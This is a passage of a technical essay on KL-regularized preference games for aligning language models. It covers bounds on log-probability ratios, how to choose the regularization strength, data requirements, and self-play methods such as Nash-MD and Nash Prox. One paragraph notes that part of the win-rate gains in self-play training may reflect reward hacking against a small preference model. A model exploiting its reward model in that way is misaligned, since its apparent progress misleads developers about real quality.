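If the higher-ranked response wins each comparison with probability q, noise multiplies all differences in win probability by 2q − 1. This has the same effect as raising the regularization strength from τ to τ/(2q − 1). In the continuum, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 reduces the top log ratio from 7.7 to 4.2 nats, the KL divergence from 2.7 to 1.2 nats, and the win rate over the reference from 90% to 70%.

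Published agreement rates give a rough idea of q. If a randomly chosen judge prefers one response with probability q, two such judges agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time. If all comparisons were equally contentious, q would be 0.83. At τ = 0.1, the log ratios would then span at most 6.5 nats, and the largest would be at most 4.7 nats.

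But some comparisons are more contentious than others. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. The limit depends on the most lopsided preferences in a game rather than the average one. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* shows how much the difficulty of the comparison matters.

In that 2026 paper, two readers agreed on 55% of the comparisons that an AI judge found hardest and on 82% of those where the judge was most confident. The corresponding values of q are 0.66 and 0.90, which allow log ratios to span up to 3.2 and 8 nats, respectively.

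Some datasets show even less agreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two screened experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons in MultiPref, a public preference dataset. If the experts chose opposite responses in every disagreement, they would agree no more often than chance, and the equilibrium policy would stay very close to the reference. But they used a five-point scale, so some disagreements may be milder.

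The game depends on the probabilities that the preference model outputs, which can be far more extreme than people's actual preferences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example.

In that paper's test on 490 pairs, a language model's token probabilities gave the first response an average preference of 0.98 in the most confident group, but that response won only 61% of the time. In a two-response game at τ = 0.1, a preference of 0.98 shifts the log odds by 4.8 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 120, while a preference of 0.61 shifts them by 1.1 nats, a factor of 3. Asking the model to state a probability in words reduced the error. In the most confident group, the stated probability averaged 0.88 and the observed rate was 0.76.

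Replacing human judges with a panel of models can also widen the range. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and language models more than 90%. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice, these rates give spans of about 7.7 and 8.9 nats, although the annotators could also declare a tie. The models' agreement may partly reflect shared biases, in which case the extra movement away from the reference policy does not serve anyone's preferences.

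### Cycles

Strong preferences can still leave the reference unchanged. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the reference gives each a probability of 1/3. Every response wins half its comparisons with this even mixture, as in the annotators' milder cycle, so the tilt changes nothing and every log ratio is 0 for any τ. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the uniform policy is also a fixed point of repeated IPO training on such a cycle, though training may oscillate around it rather than converge.

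The result depends on the reference as well as the cycle. If the reference gives A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 gives them about 0.51, 0.03 and 0.46. C beats A, the reference's usual response, and its log-probability rises by 3.8 nats. B's rises by 1.2 nats even though B loses to A, because B beats C, which has become common. In general, the equilibrium equals the reference only if every response that the reference can produce wins exactly half its comparisons with the reference.

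### The closest match to a language model

The continuum game most resembles, of these games, a language model writing long responses. If the tokens of a 200-token response have an average log probability of −1 under the reference policy, the response has probability e^(−200). A gain of 10 nats raises this only to e^(−190), so the response's ties with itself hardly affect its win probability.

The summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues is consistent with this picture. At their τ of 0.008, the continuum predicts a win rate over the reference of 99.2%, and their trained models won between 94% and 99% of comparisons. This is weak evidence, because a different model judged the results and training may have stopped short of equilibrium. But the high win rates show that the judge was far from random, since no win rate can exceed the judge's largest preference probability.

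The continuum is a poor model for short answers. As Kang notes, responses are discrete sequences of tokens, and when a prompt asks for "yes" or "no", two responses can have almost all the probability. The two-response game is the better model in that case.

Ties can have the same effect on long responses. If a judge of mathematical solutions checks only the final answer, correct solutions tie with one another, as do incorrect ones. All correct solutions then have the same log ratio, and the log odds of a correct solution rise by 5 nats at τ = 0.1. Maximizing a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect solutions would raise them by 10 nats at the same τ. When training rewards at least one success in k attempts, the formula of Matrenok and colleagues gives a rise of k(1 − p)^(k−1)/τ, where p is the trained model's success rate. With two attempts, a 90% success rate and τ = 0.1, the rise is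 only 2 nats.

Chen and colleagues suggest another departure from an even ranking, in which a small "head" of good responses often competes above a long tail of responses that lose to every response in the head. In their formal version, a head response beats a tail response with probability greater than 8/9. If the tail responses roughly tie with one another, the tail acts much like the single response B in the three-response game.

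Real preferences also contain some cycles. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare responses from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences violated transitivity on about 4% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo violated it on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the violation rates of the three judges ranged from 4.7% for GPT-4o to 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

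*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in a language model's preferences may arise from a mixture of consistent rankings, as cycles among annotators do. Whatever their source, cycles narrow the spread of win probabilities, so a game with cycles has a smaller largest log ratio than the 7.7 nats of the continuum.

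## Choosing the regularization strength

A developer rarely knows in advance which responses will win or how often, so they have to choose τ using limits that hold for every game. The most useful limit applies to sets of responses. At equilibrium, any kind of response appears at most e^(1/τ) times as often as under the reference policy, so the largest increase the developer will accept determines a minimum value of τ.

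### From a tolerance to a value of τ

Suppose the reference policy shows an unwanted behavior with probability ε, and the developer wants the trained policy to show it with probability at most δ. The bound guarantees this if e^(1/τ) ε ≤ δ, which means

τ ≥ 1/log(δ/ε).

To keep a one-in-a-million behavior from becoming more common than one in a thousand, τ must be at least 1/log(1,000) ≈ 0.145. The allowed increase is exponential in 1/τ, so halving τ to 0.072 raises it from a thousandfold to a millionfold.

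Replacing e^(1/τ) with the exact maximum for antisymmetric games, τ(e^(1/τ) − 1), lowers the minimum τ in this example from 0.145 to 0.110. A developer can lower it further, to 0.087, by clipping the preference model's outputs to the range from 0.2 to 0.8, which keeps all log ratios within 0.6/τ. However, training then no longer distinguishes a response that wins 80% of the time from one that always wins.

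Preserving a behavior requires a separate calculation, using the lower limit of −1/(2τ). If refusals must remain at least a tenth as common as under the reference policy, then τ must be at least 1/(2 log 10) ≈ 0.217, which is higher than in the first example.

The formula also requires a value for ε, which the developer has to estimate by sampling. If a behavior never appears in a million samples from the reference policy, its probability could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. Using that figure raises the minimum τ from 0.145 to 0.172. The samples should be responses to the prompts the guarantee is meant to cover, since ε may be far higher on prompts that invite the behavior.

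### What each value allows

The last two columns of this table describe the continuous ranking, the game with the largest possible KL divergence from the reference.

| τ | Bound on the log ratio (nats) | Bound as a factor | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Win rate over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.2 × 10^4 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 7.0 | 95% |
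| 0.01 | 100 | 2.7 × 10^43 | 45.4 | 99% |
| 0.008 | 125 | 1.9 × 10^54 | 57.7 | 99.2% |

The effect of a 125-nat bound depends on the response's probability under the reference policy. At τ = 0.008, the equilibrium can raise the log probability of the earlier 200-token response from −200 to at most −75, so that exact text remains practically impossible. A similar 100-token response starts at −100, so the bound would not prevent its probability from reaching 1.

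As τ decreases, the bound stops restricting kinds of behavior well before it stops restricting individual texts, because a kind of behavior is far more probable than any one of its texts. A behavior with reference probability one in a million becomes certain if its log-probability rises by 13.8 nats, so the bound restricts it only if τ is above 0.072. For a behavior at one in a billion, the threshold is 0.048. At τ = 0.008, the bound restricts only behaviors with a reference probability below about 5 × 10^−55. These are too rare for a developer to measure by sampling from the reference model.

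### Values in published work

In the summarization experiment described earlier, the researchers tried τ = 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005, which give bounds of 50, 100, 125 and 200 nats. They used 0.008 for the models they compared. They estimated the KL divergence as a sum over the tokens of a response, so the bound applies with their τ. Even at τ = 0.02, the bound does not restrict any behavior with a reference probability above about 2 × 10^−22.

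For their comparison model, which maximized a reward score, they tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.2 and used 0.05. This weight was larger than the other model's, but it did not give a tighter bound. The reward scores had no fixed range, so the model's log ratios can exceed 1/0.05 = 20 nats.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing self-play methods, in which a model trains against its own latest version, lack explicit regularization toward the reference policy. For these methods τ is zero, so the bound is infinite.

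Tang and colleagues add a penalty to one of them, Self-Play Policy Optimization (SPPO). For their best version of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, they used a weight of 0.5 on the usual KL divergence, KL(π, π_ref), and 0.1 on the reversed one, KL(π_ref, π). It would be a mistake to read 0.5 as τ and conclude that log ratios stay within 2 nats. Their loss is

average of [log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]² + λ × penalty,

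where π_t is the current policy, η is a step size and λ is the weight of the penalty. The first update from π_t pushes toward a higher win probability with strength 2η and toward the reference with strength λ. The two pushes balance where they would in a game with

τ = λ/(2η).

With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, τ is 0.25 if η = 1 and 0.00025 if η = 1,000. The bound is 4 nats in the first case and 4,000 nats in the second, so it cannot be determined from the penalty weight alone.

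The bound from the usual KL term still holds when a reversed KL term is added, with τ computed from the usual term's weight alone. This is because the reversed term also pulls each response's probability toward its reference value, whether it is above or below that value. Without the usual term, the reversed term would give no useful limit, as the earlier example of a rare but unbeatable response showed.

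Two other conventions can change the effective τ. Some training code averages log probabilities over the tokens of a response instead of adding them. If every response has 200 tokens, a weight of 0.1 on the average is the same as τ = 0.0005 on the sum, and the bound is 2,000 nats instead of 10. The scale of the payoff also matters. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the payoff has twice the range of a win probability, so a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to τ = 0.05.

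### What a smaller τ gains

A smaller penalty brings the equilibrium closer to that of the unpenalized game, where no opponent wins more than half the time. The equilibrium condition gives a limit on how far a penalized equilibrium can fall short of this:

P(π ≻ π*) ≤ 1/2 + τ (KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π*, π_ref)).

An opponent whose KL divergence from the reference is 3 nats larger than that of π* can beat π* in up to 80% of comparisons at τ = 0.1, but in at most 52.4% at τ = 0.008.

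In the continuous ranking, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1 raises the win rate against the reference policy from 58% to 90%. Lowering it further to 0.008 adds only nine points, while the KL divergence grows from 2.7 to 57.7 nats and the bound from 10 to 125. A developer who can accept a 90% win rate can therefore keep τ at 0.1, where the bound still restricts rare behaviors.

These win rates also come from the preference model itself, so part of the gain may be reward hacking. Tang and colleagues trained with a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts win rates for response length. Without a penalty, Mistral-7B's win rate peaked at about 29% in the third of nine training rounds. It reached 34.2% in three rounds with the usual KL penalty, and 35.4% with both penalties. Responses also became more varied.

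This is good evidence that removing the penalty entirely can hurt even when winning is the only goal. The size of the effect is less certain, because Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty but ran the unpenalized method with its default settings, and the gain for the smaller model, Gemma-2B, was only 1.3 points. The results also don't show that τ = 0.1 is better than τ = 0.01, since the effective τ depends on η.

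### The cost in data

The discussion so far treats the preference probabilities as known. In practice, a learner estimates them from comparisons, and a smaller τ lets the equilibrium move toward responses that rarely appear in those comparisons. Theorists measure the resulting loss by regret, which adds up, over T rounds of training, how far the current policy's worst-case payoff against any opponent falls below 1/2.

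Wu and colleagues analyze a simple method called greedy sampling. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference, and observes which one a judge prefers. It then fits a preference model to all the comparisons so far and adopts the equilibrium of the fitted game as its next policy. Earlier methods also gave uncertain responses a bonus so that the learner would try them. Wu and colleagues prove that even without this bonus, regret grows only like log T if the true preference model is among the candidates. The best earlier guarantee for general preferences grew like √T.

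The total loss over T rounds grows at most logarithmically because of the curvature of the KL penalty. The payoff is almost flat near the best reply, so a policy based on slightly wrong win probabilities loses at most 1/τ times their average squared error. The squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t after t rounds, which adds up to about log T. If the loss were proportional to the error, it would shrink like 1/√t and add up to about √T.

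The ratio bound is needed because the comparisons control the error on responses that the learner draws, while the loss depends on the error under equilibrium policies and best replies. These policies are all tilts of the reference policy with log ratios of at most 1/τ, so the average squared error under any one of them is at most e^(1/τ) times the average under the reference. For a pair of responses, the factor is e^(2/τ).

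This makes the guarantee weak when τ is small. The regret bound of Wu and colleagues contains a factor of e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10^54 at τ = 0.008. The full dependence may be worse. Lee and colleagues quote the factor as e^(9/τ), and the theorem of Wu and colleagues for a fixed dataset contains e^(8/τ). In that theorem, the sufficient number of comparisons is proportional to

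(8/τ)(e^(2/τ) + (4/τ²) e^(8/τ)).

This is about 95,000 at τ = 1 and 2 × 10^39 at τ = 0.1, before including the factors for accuracy and the number of candidate models. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores between 0 and 1, it is about 120 at τ = 1 and 8 × 10^10 at τ = 0.1.

Wu and colleagues did not test this dependence in their simulations. Their main comparison used six-response games with τ = 1. Greedy sampling learned about as fast as methods that favor uncertain responses, but its total regret was slightly higher in later rounds. The factor e^(1/τ) is only 2.7 at τ = 1, so these results do not show what happens at τ = 0.01.

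### Learning without the ratio bound

Lee and colleagues remove the exponential factor by assuming more about the preferences. Each response has a known list of d features, φ(y), and the probability that y beats y' is a fixed increasing function of

φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y'),

where Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This form can still represent cycles. They also assume feature coverage, which means that the learner has an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Let C be the average squared size of the features in the direction that this policy covers least. Since the features have length at most 1, C cannot exceed 1/d.

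Under these assumptions, the regret of greedy sampling is at most of the order of

d⁴ (log T)²/(τC).

A second bound, of order d² √T log T/√C, holds simultaneously and does not depend on τ. The guarantee therefore does not become vacuous as the penalty goes to zero, unlike a bound with an exponential factor.

Their proof uses the antisymmetry of the preference model instead of the ratio bound. When a policy plays against itself, the errors of an antisymmetric model cancel, because the true and estimated win probabilities are both 1/2. Errors therefore matter only to the extent that the worst opponent differs from the policy. The curvature of the penalty keeps this opponent close to the policy whenever the policy's shortfall is small. Together, these facts limit the shortfall to at most about 1/τ times the squared error, without the need to convert averages from one policy to another. The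 argument works for any strongly convex penalty, including some for which the ratio bound fails.

If the features are the 4,096 numbers in a language model's internal representation of a response, then 1/C is at least 4,096. At τ = 0.1, 1/(τC) is then at least 41,000, which is no better than e^(1/τ) ≈ 22,000 but far better than e^(9/τ) ≈ 10^39. At τ = 0.008, 1/(τC) is at least 512,000, while e^(1/τ) is about 10^54. These figures leave out the other factors in each bound, including d⁴ here, so neither theorem gives a practical estimate of how much data a language model needs.

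Fast learning therefore does not require the ratio bound, but the coverage condition that replaces it is hard to meet. The exploration policy must produce responses in every feature direction, including those the reference policy rarely takes, and the theorem does not limit the exploration policy's log ratios. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several models, or at several temperatures, provides enough variety. That seems plausible for a few dozen features but much less so for thousands.

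### Learning from a fixed dataset

When the comparisons already exist, the learner cannot go looking for responses that the dataset lacks. Earlier methods dealt with this through pessimism, which lowers the estimated payoff of rarely observed responses. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, show that the KL penalty makes this unnecessary. Their method fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the fitted game. With n comparisons, its shortfall is at most of the order of

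(η + η³) C_uni/n,

where C_uni measures how well the data cover the relevant pairs of responses. Their payoffs run from −1 to 1, so η = 1/(2τ). The factor η + η³ is 130 at τ = 0.1 and about 244,000 at τ = 0.008, which is large but not astronomical.

This theorem does not use the ratio bound. Zhang and colleagues need the bound only for a second algorithm, which approaches the equilibrium through repeated updates instead of computing it exactly. For that algorithm, the bound ensures that similar policies have similar penalties.

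The difficulty is that C_uni is small only if the data cover every pair in which one response comes from the equilibrium policy and the other from any policy. A developer cannot check this without already knowing the equilibrium. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, point out this circularity and instead define coverage around the reference policy, in games with any number m of players. Their error bound also shrinks as 1/n, but it contains the factor e^(m/τ). With two players and τ = 0.1, this factor is 4.9 × 10^8.

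For preference games, combining the two approaches gives a smaller factor. If the data cover pairs in which one response comes from the reference policy, the ratio bound implies that they also cover pairs in which that response comes from the equilibrium. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues then applies with C_uni at most e^(1/τ) times the coverage constant for the reference policy. The exponential factor therefore reappears when the developer states coverage in terms of a policy that is available before training.

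Wu and colleagues leave open whether their exponential factors are necessary. Some exponential factor is unavoidable if all comparisons come from the reference policy and the learner can infer nothing about one response from another. Suppose the reference gives A with probability e^(−0.4/τ) and B otherwise. If A always beats B, a learner that stays with B can guarantee itself a payoff of no more than 0.4, because an opponent can shift toward A and get at least 0.6. If A always loses, staying with B is safe. The learner cannot tell these cases apart until A appears, which takes about e^(0.4/τ) samples on average. Hedging between the two cases can at most halve the loss.

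At τ = 0.1 that is only 55 samples, so the theorems may be far too pessimistic. At τ = 0.008 it is 5 × 10^21, yet the summarization experiment used that τ with a preference model trained on fewer than 100,000 comparisons and still produced models that nearly always beat the reference. Its preference model must therefore have generalized from the summaries in its training data to new ones. At small τ, the quality of the result depends on that generalization, because the ratio bound no longer keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

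## Training by self-play without exceeding the bound

The limit of 1/τ applies to the equilibrium, but developers often stop training before reaching it. Every intermediate policy also stays within the limit if each update is exact and includes the original reference. Log ratios can exceed 1/τ if the developer drops the reference, keeps replacing it with newer policies, or trains a neural network with gradient steps.

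### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD to find the equilibrium of the regularized game. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps and penalize large changes at each step. Each step has a size η_t, with η_tτ at most 1, and consists of two operations.

Nash-MD first pulls the current policy π_t part of the way back to the reference:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − η_tτ) π_ref(y)^(η_tτ),

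where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to 1. This is a geometric mixture, which averages log probabilities instead of probabilities. If η_tτ = 0.2 and two responses have log ratios of 5 and −1 nats, the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 4.8 nats.

Nash-MD then tilts the mixture toward responses that beat it:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η_t P(y ≻ m_t)).

By the best-reply formula, this policy maximizes η_t P(π ≻ m_t) − KL(π, m_t). The mixture m_t is both the opponent and the step's starting policy.

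Fictitious play, an older method, replies at each step to the average of all past policies, and only that average converges. A developer would have to store every past language model. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference, and its latest policy converges. With step sizes η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

Under this schedule, η_0τ = 1, so the first mixture is the reference itself and π_1 is the best reply to the reference. The reference's weight in the mixture then falls to 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and is about 0.0002 by step 10,000.

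At τ = 0.1, 10,000 exact steps guarantee a divergence from the equilibrium of at most 0.08 nats. At τ = 0.008, the value in the summarization experiment, they guarantee only about 12.5 nats. This guarantee is weak because the reference policy is already within 57.7 nats of the equilibrium at this τ, and the theorem improves on that bound only after about 2,200 steps.

The proof tracks the divergence through both operations and arrives at

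KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tτ) KL(π*, π_t) + η_t (1/2 − payoff of π* against m_t) + 2η_t².

The equilibrium policy has a payoff of at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the middle term is never positive. The first term shrinks the divergence, and the last adds the error from taking a step of finite size.

That last term is larger than it needs to be. It bounds the logarithm of the tilt's normalizer, and the exponents in the tilt all lie in an interval of width η_t. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on averages of exponentials, therefore allows η_t²/8 in place of 2η_t². The same induction then gives

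KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 1/(2τ²(T + 1)),

which is sixteen times smaller. At τ = 0.008, the guarantee after 10,000 steps improves from 12.5 to 0.78 nats.

### Why exact steps stay within the bound

The KL divergence is an average over responses, so convergence in KL does not bound the log ratio of a rare response. Bounding the ratio for individual responses requires a separate argument.

Let s_t be the spread of the log ratios, the largest minus the smallest. Each policy's probabilities sum to 1, so π_t cannot give every response more probability than the reference does, or every response less. So at least one log ratio is at least 0 and at least one is at most 0, and all of them therefore lie between −s_t and s_t.

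Pulling the policy back to the reference multiplies every difference between log ratios by 1 − η_tτ. The tilt then adds η_t times a win probability to each log ratio, and this can widen a difference by at most η_t. Hence

s_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_tτ) s_t + η_t.

If s_t is at most 1/τ, the right-hand side is at most 1/τ − η_t + η_t = 1/τ. A run that starts at the reference has s_0 = 0, so its spread never exceeds 1/τ, and neither does any log ratio. If a run starts from a policy with a spread above 1/τ, each step removes at least a fraction η_tτ of the excess.

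Small steps also slow the approach to the limit. With τ = 0.1 and a constant η of 0.1, the spread is at most 6.3 nats after 100 steps.

This argument assumes nothing about the opponent or the preference model except that win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so it holds even if the preference model is wrong or the developer retrains it halfway through. It also covers online mirror descent, a form of self-play that starts each tilt from the same mixture but measures wins against π_t. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proves that this method converges too, but Munos and colleagues point out that its guaranteed speed depends on the smallest positive probability under the reference. For a language model that probability can be e^(−200) or less, and the guarantee in the Nash-MD theorem does not depend on it.

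The tighter limits derived for the equilibrium can fail during training. In the continuous ranking at τ = 0.1, the equilibrium raises the log-probability of the best response by 7.7 nats and lowers that of the worst by 2.3. The first Nash-MD step raises the best by only 2.3 and lowers the worst by 7.7, well below the equilibrium's lower limit of −1/(2τ) = −5. This happens because the reference is a weak opponent. Average responses win half their comparisons with it, and bad responses lose probability to them.

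A developer who wants to keep refusals at least a tenth as common as under the reference policy needs a τ of 0.217 at equilibrium. To guarantee this for every intermediate checkpoint using the two-sided bound, the developer needs a τ of at least 1/log 10 ≈ 0.434.

Whether the bound holds also depends on the loss. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive a similarly anchored update for image generators, but train with a logistic loss on pairs of preferred and rejected images. In the exact update, the difference in win probability between two images determines how far apart they move. Under the logistic loss, if one image always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two grows, so the limit of 1/τ no longer applies.

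### Dropping or replacing the reference

Without the pull toward the reference, the recursion becomes s_{t+1} ≤ s_t + η_t, and the spread can grow at every step. If A always beats B, their win probabilities differ by 1/2 against any opponent, so each step widens the gap between their log ratios by η_t/2. With η = 0.1, the gap reaches 50 nats after 1,000 steps and 500 after 10,000. With the reference and τ = 0.1, it levels off at 5 nats. Without the reference, the spread is bounded only by the sum of the step sizes, which grows until the developer stops training.

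Replacing the reference has a similar effect, but more gradually. If the developer repeatedly solves the game and makes each solution the new reference, each round can add up to 1/τ to the spread relative to the original model. After k rounds the spread can reach k/τ, which is the bound for a single game with strength τ/k.

The continuous ranking reaches this limit exactly. After any number of rounds, its responses are still strictly ranked and each has negligible probability, so every round adds the full 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the best response gains 7.7 nats per round. After three rounds it is about 10 billion times as likely as under the original reference, although each round stayed within the bound.

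Some methods deliberately replace the reference. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) describes one such method, COMAL, which repeatedly solves a penalized game and makes the solution the new reference. It is designed to reach the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, which can be arbitrarily far from the original model.

### Repeated IPO with refreshed references

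Chen and colleagues study the cases in between. In each round of their model, the developer trains with IPO, which finds the best reply to a fixed opponent under the KL penalty. Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and λ, determine the reference and the opponent for each round. The reference is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1 − α), so α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the latest policy. The opponent is the latest policy with probability λ and a fixed policy otherwise.

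Their update rule gives the recursion

s_{t+1} ≤ α s_t + 1/τ,

so a run that starts at the reference keeps its spread below 1/(τ(1 − α)). At τ = 0.1 this is 10 nats for α = 0, 20 for α = 0.5 and 100 for α = 0.9. For α = 1 there is no limit. If the process settles down with λ = 1, it does so at the equilibrium of a game with strength τ(1 − α), so a developer who sets τ = 0.1 and α = 0.9 is really playing with τ = 0.01.

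The limit does not depend on λ. Chen and colleagues state a similar limit for neighboring responses, but theirs has an extra factor of λ that does not follow from their update rule. With that factor, the policy would always return to the reference at λ = 0, but training against a fixed opponent moves the policy away from the reference.

**Oscillation.** Take a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and a uniform reference. Chen and colleagues show that the policy oscillates around the even mixture without converging if

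α² + a²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

In the annotators' cycle, where a = 1/6, training against the latest policy at τ = 0.1 is stable with a fixed reference but oscillates once α exceeds about 0.27. If only half of the opponent's responses come from the latest policy, α can rise to about 0.88 before training oscillates.

The oscillation comes from the step size. Each round of IPO moves fully to a best reply, which corresponds to η = 1/τ in online mirror descent. The same calculation for smaller steps and a fixed reference shows that a small error shrinks if η is below 2τ/(τ² + a²/3). When each response in the cycle always beats the next and τ = 0.1, this threshold is about 2.1, while a full best reply has η = 10. A policy that oscillates with α below 1 still stays within the limit of 1/(τ(1 − α)), so satisfying a bound on the log ratio does not show that training has converged.

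**Stability.** For arbitrary preferences among K responses, Chen and colleagues prove convergence to a single policy from any starting point if

α + λ(K − 1)/(4τ) < 1.

With four responses, a fixed reference and λ = 1, τ must exceed 0.75. For a language model, K is extremely large, so this version of the condition is useless unless λ is almost zero. A second version replaces K − 1 with the largest number of responses that any one response does not tie with, which helps only if nearly all comparisons are ties.

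**Entropy collapse.** Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are, and is zero when the policy always gives the same one. Chen and colleagues consider strongly transitive preferences, in which responses have a ranking and, if A ranks above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as the preference for A over B or for B over C. Bradley–Terry preferences have this property. If α = 1 and each response is strictly better than the next in at least one comparison, the policy ends up always producing the top response, and its log ratios to the responses below grow at least linearly with the number of rounds.

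For α below 1, they prove that the policy stops short of this, but they also give a lower bound on the top response's probability that approaches 1 as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows. Their conclusion that collapse depends little on the reference is too strong, because they bound how much the top response gains relative to the reference and then treat that gain as if the reference had not favored the other responses to begin with.

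Suppose response A always beats response B, the reference gives A a probability of e^(−60), and τ = 0.1, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5. Their formula gives A a final probability above 0.99. But the log odds of A can rise by only 0.5/(0.1 × 0.1) = 50 nats, from −60 to −10, which leaves A with a probability of about 0.00005. So a partly anchored process can still keep a response rare if the reference gives it a low enough probability.

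Chen and colleagues tested the theory on preferences built from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored model responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four responses each. For every pair of responses, they picked one attribute at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. They kept the 4,924 sets of preferences that were strongly transitive and the 118 that had cycles, and excluded the rest. They simulated 3,000 rounds on each set, starting from the uniform policy.

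In their example of a cyclic set, the policy converged in a baseline run but oscillated when they raised α from 0.45 to 0.9, and also when they kept α at 0.45 and set λ/τ to 8. Across all 118 cyclic sets, the oscillations grew on average with α and λ/τ, though their size varied widely from set to set. On the strongly transitive sets, entropy fell nearly to zero as α and λ/τ rose. When they varied λ separately, however, training more often against the latest policy slightly increased the final entropy, contrary to what their theorem suggests.

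These simulations have only four possible responses and don't use a language model. The cycles are also partly a product of the method, because comparing each pair on a different attribute can create a cycle that isn't in any single annotator's preferences. Even with this method, only 1.6% of the prompts produced a cycle, so the evidence for collapse is more relevant to ordinary training than the evidence for oscillation.

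### A moving anchor beside the fixed one

A developer can use the latest policy to stabilize training while keeping the original reference. Tiapkin and colleagues do this with a proximal-point method, which solves a series of easier games. Each game keeps the penalty of τ per nat of divergence from π_ref and adds a penalty of cτ per nat of divergence from the previous solution π_k. The added penalty disappears once the solutions stop changing, so the series converges to the same equilibrium π*.

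Solving one of these games exactly gives

log ratio under π_{k+1} = (p(y)/τ + c × log ratio under π_k)/(1 + c) + constant,

where p(y) is the win probability against π_{k+1}. The new spread is therefore at most a weighted average of 1/τ and the old spread. A series that starts at the reference never exceeds 1/τ, however many games it contains. COMAL also centers each game on the previous solution, but it lets go of the original reference, which is why its limit grows with every round.

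With c = 10, the divergence KL(π*, π_k) shrinks by a factor of at least 1.05 per game. At this rate, reducing the largest possible divergence at τ = 0.008 from 57.7 nats to below 1 would take 84 exactly solved games. Each game is easier than the original because its total penalty is eleven times as strong. Tiapkin and colleagues also prove that the largest difference between log π_k and log π* shrinks at the same rate, up to an error from solving the games inexactly. This result is more informative here than the Nash-MD theorem because it applies to single responses.

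The method was developed for policies with adjustable parameters, such as neural networks. The convergence proof for plain self-play with gradient steps requires τ to be large enough relative to constants that describe the network. The proof leaves open whether self-play itself needs this condition, but self-play did not improve steadily in experiments with small τ. With the added penalty, the proof no longer requires the condition.

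Nash Prox, the practical version of the method, replaces the previous solution with a running average of the network's weights. In the experiments, Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, was trained with a 2-billion-parameter preference model, and a 27-billion-parameter model judged the results. Against the supervised starting model, Nash Prox won 94.3% of comparisons and online IPO, which lacks the moving anchor, won 93.6%. Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of direct comparisons. The moving anchor seems to help, but win rates don't measure how far any response moved from the reference.

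### What changes with neural networks

A neural network cannot carry out an exact update, because nobody can compute and rescale the probabilities of all possible responses. Munos and colleagues use gradient steps instead. They draw a response y from the current policy and a response y' from the opponent, and change the network's weights in the direction

∇ log π(y) × [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

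The first factor is the change in weights that makes y more likely. The bracket is positive if y wins by enough to outweigh its log ratio.

If every probability could be set freely, these steps would stop only when the bracket, averaged over opponents' responses, was the same for every y. The policy would then be an exponential tilt of the reference by win probabilities, so it would obey the two-sided bound. The spread argument does not apply before that point. A gradient step moves each response in proportion to its current probability, so a response that has become very rare hardly moves, while an exact step corrects every log ratio by the same fraction. Shared weights add the problem described earlier, in which making one response more likely also makes another more likely.

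Munos and colleagues also depart from the theory by drawing the opponent's response y' from a geometric mixture in which the reference has a fixed weight β. In the theorem, this weight falls toward zero. With a fixed β above zero, training to completion finds a best reply to the mixture, which in general is not the equilibrium. They suggest letting β decay as future work.

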